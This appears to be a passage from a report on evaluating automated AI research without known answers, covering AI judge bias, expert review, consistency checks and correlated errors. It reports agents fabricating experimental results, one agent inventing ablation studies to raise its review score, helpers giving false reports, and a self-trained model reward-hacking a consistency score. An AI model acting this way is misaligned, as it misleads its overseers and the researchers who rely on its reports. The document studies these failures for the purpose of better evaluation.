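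Both quantities are rates. If a judge wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. An accurate judge can still be badly biased if most of its few mistakes favour itself. The criteria were unit tests with definite answers, so clear wording does not remove the bias. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias varied greatly between judges, and some were harsher on their own answers than on other models'.

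Hiding the author's identity seems to help very little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), it removed only about 8% of the bias in judging medical answers. One plausible reason is that a model that misunderstood a question when answering it may misunderstand it again when grading.

The bias can also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this with judges that grade only other models' answers, including some from the same family. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge came from the same developer as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the second-most integrity passes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. An evaluator should therefore use at least one judge from a different developer.

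### Asking experts to grade the finished work

Experts can also grade the work once it exists. This takes more of their time, but they can object to faults that nobody anticipated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study of two unpublished papers mentioned earlier, uses a version of this method that it calls "shadow evaluation". Each paper's authors graded an agent's attempt at the paper's central question as they would a conference submission.

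Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model usage, additional computing credits, web access and several AI reviewing tools.

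The authors gave the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experimental choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. Both praised the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable.

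The researchers identified five failure modes:

- **Poor judgement about what is publishable.** The agents tested ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked data sets, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- **Too little backtracking.** One agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
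- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their model-usage budget.
- **Instruction drift.** Both papers exceeded the page limit. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

Written criteria could easily have covered the page limit and the exploration time, but the choices that Africa found bizarre would have been much harder to anticipate.

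The agents' own AI reviewers rejected every draft and raised many of the same problems as the experts. But they listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both papers were poor, so we can't tell from the study whether these reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. Giving them a few strong papers by people would have helped to answer that.

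Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence of the overall success rate. Even if agents succeeded on 78% of such questions, they would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The logs are more informative because they show how the agents failed. The researchers also reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

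The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. These biases might get a borderline paper rejected, but neither paper was close to acceptance.

In the shadow evaluations, the researchers found no significant reward hacking in the two papers, but the same model failed the integrity test on all 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*. Different definitions explain part of the gap. The researchers looked for hidden or misrepresented results, while *Into the Unknown* also fails a paper if it doesn't match its code. The shadow evaluations also had a lead agent with instructions to double-check its helpers, and it caught five false or misleading reports. An integrity failure rate therefore means little without the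 exact criteria and setup.

### How good are AI reviewers of research?

AI reviewers can write useful criticism. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

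The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. They could make at most five points per paper, whereas the human reviews averaged nearly nine, and a reviewer who lists only their strongest points will usually make better points on average. The journals had published all 82 papers, so the study doesn't test whether AI reviewers can spot fabricated research. The AI reviewers overlapped with each other far more than people did (21% against 3%), so a panel of them adds less than the same number of independent reviewers would.

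At the AAAI conference, every main-track submission received an AI review. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

Matching human decisions is a weak test of an AI reviewer because those decisions are unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. In each, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

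Breaking a judgement into specific questions may make AI judges more accurate. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated ideas, experiment plans and papers with human originals. Checklist scores correlated with human judgements at 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.57 to 0.64 for GPT-6 Astra's overall ratings.

This evidence is weak because it comes from only 20 examples. At that sample size, a correlation near 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.13. Si and colleagues also chose the checklist's weights to maximise agreement with people, which would inflate the result if they measured agreement on the same examples. More importantly, they derived each checklist from the human original, so their method can't grade work on a problem nobody has solved.

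### Papers about experiments that never ran

A reviewer who sees only the paper usually can't tell whether the experiments happened. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written research in which half the cases contained hidden faults in the method. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the code, logs and other files, they were right 81.5% of the time. The paper also cites a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under some conditions.

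Fabrication is common enough to matter. *MLR-Bench* (2025) gave agents 201 open-ended research tasks based on conference workshops, and reports that they often fabricated experimental results. According to Lee and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. Those agents are now old, but the many false claims in *Into the Unknown* show that newer ones still have the problem.

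Feedback from an AI reviewer can lead a writing agent to invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that when a reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it matters, the agent often invented them, and its review score went up. To prevent this, the developers told the agent not to invent data and gave it the real experimental results. Providing the real results proved particularly important.

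*FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that produces papers at scale. It rejects current AI reviewers as not good enough to evaluate the system's output, and uses human experts and an audit of each paper against its source files. Someone judging a trained model from its developer's report has the same problem as a reviewer with only a manuscript, and also needs the logs, data and evaluation code.

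### What does a novelty rating predict?

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' ratings with measured performance. Agents worked on seven problems from recent research competitions. An agent could change its method but not the scoring code, and the version that did best on development data was then evaluated on a hidden test. The best agent, which ran on a 2024 model, closed 9.3% of the gap between the starting solution and the top human entry.

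An AI judge also rated how novel the agents' solutions were. The rank correlation between these ratings and the solutions' performance was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that the solutions were in the same order on both.

Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of the field that this doesn't prove AI judges can't recognise novelty, because performance doesn't measure novelty. A carefully tuned familiar method can win a competition, and a new idea can fail. To test the novelty ratings, researchers would need to compare them with ratings from experts who know the earlier work.

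The correlation does show that novelty ratings were useless for picking the best-performing solutions, though this may not apply to better agents. On several of the seven tasks, nearly all the agents scored close to the starting solution, so there was little difference in performance to predict. Poor implementation could also have hidden the value of good ideas. When the researchers gave GPT-4o ideas from top human entries and published papers, its average score fell from 5.4% to 3.5%.

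### Which properties of a trained model can criteria capture?

Most of this evidence concerns research papers, so applying it to trained models takes some extrapolation. For a 550-billion-parameter model with no human comparison, an evaluator could require that:

- the model beats its starting checkpoint by a stated margin on fresh questions;
- it loses no more than one point on any of a list of general skills;
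- at least 99% of its calls to software tools have a valid format;
- the logs account for all of its training data, and none of that data overlaps with the tests.

People can specify these properties in advance, and a program can check most of them without an AI judge. A model that lacks any of them has a definite fault, whatever a human team might have achieved.

Criteria work less well for qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as tact or knowing when to ask a question. An evaluator can break such a quality into smaller items. HealthBench, for example, uses 48,562 criteria to grade answers in 5,000 medical conversations. But the judge still has to interpret each criterion. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on HealthBench criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. For these qualities, experts should check a sample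 of the verdicts.

A list also can't cover faults that nobody has thought of. Experts who read a sample of the model's answers may notice some of these faults and add criteria for later models. As with a held-out test, the evaluator should keep some criteria hidden from the loop. Otherwise the loop may learn to satisfy the judge, much as the writing agent did when it invented ablation studies.

A model that meets every condition could still be much worse than one a human team would have trained with the same budget.

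## Can inconsistent answers expose errors when the right answer is unknown?

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer to a question can sometimes still tell that two answers can't both be right. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, it has made a mistake whether or not it rains. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing models on questions that people can't answer.

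The method uses rules of the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers, which may be unknown. P is a relation between the questions, such as "the second question asks whether the first event will fail to happen", and a person can check whether it holds. If P holds, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q, such as "the two probabilities add up to 1". The evaluator asks the model all n questions. If its answers break Q, at least one is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

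### Two worked examples

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that plays far better than any person, so people can't easily check how it evaluates a difficult position. It rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Now make the mirror image: give White's position to Black and Black's to White, and let the other side move. The player to move faces exactly the same game, so both positions have the same true value, v. Suppose the engine rates the original 0.30 and the mirror image −0.10. Whatever v is,

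|0.30 − v| + |−0.10 − v| ≥ 0.40

so at least one of the ratings is off by 0.20 or more.

Similarly, suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. If the right probability is p, then

|0.6 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.10

so at least one forecast is off by 0.05 or more. Someone who trusted both forecasts would also lose money. They would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.10 to get back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

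The same gap can be more serious near 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the second treats an event as having either an 11% or a 1% chance. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measure how much a trader could be sure of winning from the forecaster in a simulated market. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

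−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure.

### Metamorphic testing

Since 1998, software engineers have had a similar method, called metamorphic testing, for checking programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, nobody knows offhand the hundredth digit of sin(1.234), but a program that computes sines must give the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain.

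A violation proves an error only if the rule applies, which is harder to ensure with ordinary language than with sines. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other models that are now old. About 18% of the tests failed. They examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. A false alarm can occur, for instance, when a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, so that different answers are correct.

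Even chess has traps of this kind. Reflecting a board from left to right preserves the game only if neither side can still castle.

### Violation rates in chess and forecasting

Fluri and colleagues tested the 2023 version of Leela on hundreds of thousands of positions. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
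|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirror the position, as in the example above | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Severe failures were rare, but some were consequential. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

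The violation rate also depends on how the evaluator picks the positions. An evolutionary search for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did.

The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For an event and its negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

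| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can move only one way over time, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes row looks worse partly because its score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just 0.04 reaches the threshold. Random variation doesn't explain most of the failures, because asking exactly the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it did.

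### Do current models still fail?

The best models now pass the simple checks, at least when the prompt contains the evidence they need. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one problem, newspapers of varying reliability report on whether a factory will close. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate chats, it also estimates the chance that one newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

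0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its calculated answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Averaging several answers would remove noise but not these inconsistencies.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, got much worse results with forecasts of real events. They checked the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models for Dutch books. When they asked related questions in separate chats, violation rates were above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. Asking the questions in one chat lowered the rate to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. These models were weaker than Potash's best two and had to draw on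 their own knowledge of the world, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

An evaluator should ask related questions in separate chats. A model that can see its first answer can make the second match it without making either more accurate.

Language models also rate rotated chess positions inconsistently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 pairs of pawnless positions. The positions in each pair differed only by a half-turn of the board. The most consistent model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal.

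More computation makes some systems more consistent. Leela's failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 when Fluri and colleagues let it search eight times as many positions. But Potash found that language models' answers were no more consistent when a rewording led the models to reason for longer.

### How well does inconsistency predict error?

Inconsistent answers are less accurate on average. In Potash's tests, a model's direct answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times as much error on its inconsistent items as on its consistent ones. This is partly arithmetic, because when two estimates are far apart, at least one of them must have a large error.

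Consistency checks are less reliable for comparing different forecasters. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 or 0). On two sets of questions, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. An evaluator therefore can't assume a convenient check will rank models by accuracy.

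### Why passing proves little

A program that returns 0 for every input passes the sine test, and a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording checks.

Real models also make consistent mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then varied each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options. They counted an answer as consistent if its agreement score across the variants was at least 0.8 out of 1.

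| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency is a useful warning, since inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones. But 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, and for most of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Discarding the inconsistent answers would cut the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%, and would discard about two right answers for every wrong one.

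### What happens when a loop trains on the checks?

A loop that uses consistency as its score can raise that score without becoming more accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to each problem. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. But on one data set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Testing it on a small set of problems with known answers would have shown when to stop training.

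Milder pressure to pass one consistency check can also improve a model's results on that check without making the model more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations on negated questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency rules and found no reliable improvement on other rules or in accuracy.

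Arithmetic helps explain why accuracy barely changes. If the forecasts are 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, the nearest consistent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Moving to that pair improves the average Brier score by only 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the score falls from 0.2050 to 0.2025.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found much the same with forecasts from GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them also removed every violation, but made the score 4.0% worse. A model they trained for the job improved the score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82–90%. Its training also rewarded accuracy on events with known outcomes, so this result doesn't show that consistency alone is a good training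 target.

### Building checks for a new model

Suppose a loop has trained a 550-billion-parameter model, and the evaluator wants to know whether to trust its predictions about experiments that nobody has run. The evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write questions about planned experiments, such as "Will this data mixture raise the score by at least one point?"
2. Add related questions whose answers logic constrains. A rise of at least three points can't be more likely than a rise of at least one.
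3. Have people check a sample of the pairs, to estimate how often the rule really applies.
4. Ask every question in a separate chat, and repeat some questions word for word to measure noise.
5. Put the same questions to the starting checkpoint, and calculate the score of a forecaster that always answers 50%.
6. Keep some kinds of check hidden from the loop.
7. Test the model on some similar questions with known answers, to see how many of its errors are consistent.

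Many research judgements can't be checked this way. For example, "Is this the best experiment to run next?" has no second question with a logically related answer. An evaluator can present two proposals in both orders and conclude that a model is unreliable if its preference changes, but a model that prefers the same proposal both times may still have bad judgement. Other relations between answers hold only most of the time. A larger training run usually reaches a lower loss, so a prediction that it won't is a reason to investigate, not proof of a mistake.

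### What a violation rate means

Rule violations give a minimum number of errors. Suppose the evaluator also asks 1,000 pairs of factual questions, with no question in more than one pair, and 120 pairs break their rule. If reviewers find that the rule applies to 90% of those pairs, about 108 pairs contain at least one wrong answer. That makes at least 108 wrong answers out of 2,000, or 5.4%. The true error rate could be 6% or 60%, because the test misses wrong answers that don't break a rule. If no pairs had broken their rule, the minimum would be zero, however many answers were wrong.

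If the starting checkpoint broke the rule in only 40 pairs, training has probably made the model less consistent. The model may still have become more accurate, for example if the starting checkpoint gave the same unhelpful answer to most questions.

A violation rate also cannot show whether people would have trained a better model. Leela plays better chess than any person, even though it gave clearly different ratings to equivalent boards in about a fifth of the pawnless positions.

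## When does agreement between independent pipelines count as evidence?

A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass a consistency check. A second system can expose the mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. The value of agreement therefore depends on how likely the second system was to disagree if the first was wrong.

### Four kinds of cross-check

Suppose an automated loop reports that its new recipe raised a model's score from 60 to 66. A second pipeline could check this in four ways.

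| Cross-check | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files, a lucky seed (if the rerun uses new ones) | Bugs in the code, test questions in the training data |
| Reimplement the method from its description | Bugs, and steps that the description leaves out | Mistakes in the description itself |
| Give the same question to a different system | Results that depend on one system's choice of method | Misconceptions that both systems share, flaws in shared data |
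| Have a second system re-evaluate the finished model | Grading bugs, and overfitting to the original test (if the second system uses new questions) | Faults that neither system tests for, and whether the recipe would work again |

Rerunning the code is the weakest check because it repeats most mistakes exactly. In their survey of the field, Zhang and colleagues describe an older test of scientific programming in which an agent's programs ran on 92.2% of tasks but succeeded on only 32.4%. For about 60% of the tasks, a rerun would show that the program runs but would produce the same wrong result.

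Grading more answers with the same checker has a similar problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines an automatic checker that grades eight answers from one small model to each problem. The checker's mistakes on the eight answers were so similar that they held about as much information as 1.7 independent mistakes.

Reimplementing an analysis in different software is more demanding. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* reports that this worked for a study of electrical activity in the brain. When a result holds up in different software, a bug in one package is a much less likely explanation for it.

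Trying a different system can also show whether a failure is specific to one model. In the shadow evaluations, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems as Claude Opus 4.8.

Re-evaluating a large model usually takes less compute than any other check because it needs no training. An outsider with access to Shi and colleagues' 550-billion-parameter checkpoint could test it on new puzzles without repeating the run. Public examples of one automated loop replicating another loop's trained model seem to be very rare, so the best evidence on how well cross-checks work comes from computer programs, data analyses and test questions.

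### How much does a second opinion add?

Suppose two checkers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors. It is 0 if an error by one checker doesn't change the other's chance of error, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. When ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of questions.

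| Error correlation | Both wrong | Checkers agree | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 98% | 9.3% |

Checkers with correlated errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Agreement multiplies the odds that the first checker is right by 9 if the checkers' errors are independent, but by only 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

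A similar calculation applies when several pipelines estimate a number, such as a model's error rate, and the evaluator averages their estimates. If each estimate has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n pipelines are worth:

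m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten pipelines with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

Even this can be too optimistic, because a correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together and so misses an error that is the same everywhere. If every pipeline overstates every score by three points, their errors could have a correlation of zero and their average score would still be three points too high.

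### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever the two agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. This form of reference-free evaluation relies on the two versions rarely making the same mistake.

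*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted program.

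The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led two or more to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end, but these programmers handled only the zero case. The preliminary analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers don't explain them.

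Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, after an automated loop has fixed every fault its own tests reveal, a larger share of the remaining faults may be ones that similar systems also miss. Knight and Leveson stress that they studied only one application, and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless.

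Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind the teams' joint failures. By analogy, slightly different prompts are probably not enough to make two copies of an agent independent.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

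Most of these joint failures came from one geometry problem, deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

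Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs and took the majority's output. Failures fell from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very unreliable program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs each, and none failed on more than 419. Voting removed unusual faults very well but did almost nothing about the common fault when two members of a group had it.

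### Seventy teams with one data set

The programs had a specification that defined the right output, but researchers usually have to make more choices of their own. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes a project in which 70 teams received the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested nine hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task, and answered yes or no to each.

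The teams analyzed identical data but got different results. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) calls this the many-analysts problem. In automated research, one pipeline's answer may likewise reflect its choices about cleaning the data or fitting a model. Running several pipelines that make different choices can show whether the answer depends on those choices.

All 70 teams analysed the same 108 people, so agreement between the teams would not show that those people were typical. Suppose that half of the variance in each team's estimate comes from the choice of people and half from the team's analysis. The estimates then have a correlation of 0.5, and the 70 teams provide as much evidence as 70 / 35.5 ≈ 2 independent studies. Similarly, if loops all use one test set whose questions happen to favour a recipe, every loop will overrate that recipe.

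AI pipelines might also agree more than human teams because they make the same arbitrary choices. Wen and colleagues' agents quickly converged on similar ideas when given no starting suggestions. An evaluator who gave one question to 70 copies of such an agent could easily mistake agreement from shared arbitrary choices for a robust finding.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other. If models picked wrong answers at random, the figures would be 33% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people working separately would probably also agree more often than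 chance.

Models' errors can overlap even more on specialist questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

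*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

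Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent. That comparison may overstate how independent people are, because it draws labels at random from each item's pooled answers and ignores any habits that particular annotators share.

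Two other studies find even higher correlations on numerical tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unknown quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The last column of the table gives the results of the formula for m.

| Task | Models | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
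|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Choosing the better of two answers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Rough numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 15 | 0.64–0.67 | 1.5 |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The estimation figures exclude extreme values or limit their influence. Including them in full would raise the correlation to 0.83. The forecasting figure partly reflects events nobody could have predicted. If three excellent forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models still look unusually similar, although the human figures come from a different study.

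### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Apparently so. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two models of given accuracy would reach by chance:

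similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each model was compared only with models from other developers, so copying within a company doesn't explain the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main explanation either. In Kohli's study, keeping only the best judge from each family raised the average correlation from 0.39 to about 0.44.

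Stronger models can still share fewer errors in total, even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two weak checkers each have an error rate of 20%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, while two strong checkers each have an error rate of 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The weak pair is wrong together on 8.8% of questions and the strong pair on 3.1%. Agreement between the strong checkers is therefore more reliable, but the second strong checker adds less because it shares 62% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 44% for the weak pair.

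These studies tested models that are now outdated, so the trend may not have continued. Still, it would be unwise to assume the newest models are more independent.

Similarity also affects the fourth kind of cross-check, in which one model grades another. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

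### Does a different model family help?

Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. With one method of reading each model's verdict from its internal activations, the error correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method of reading the activations, that share was slightly higher across families.

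Making checkers more accurate often helps more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose two checkers from the same family each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both checkers will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces that rate to 8.2%. Keeping the same family and correlation but lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

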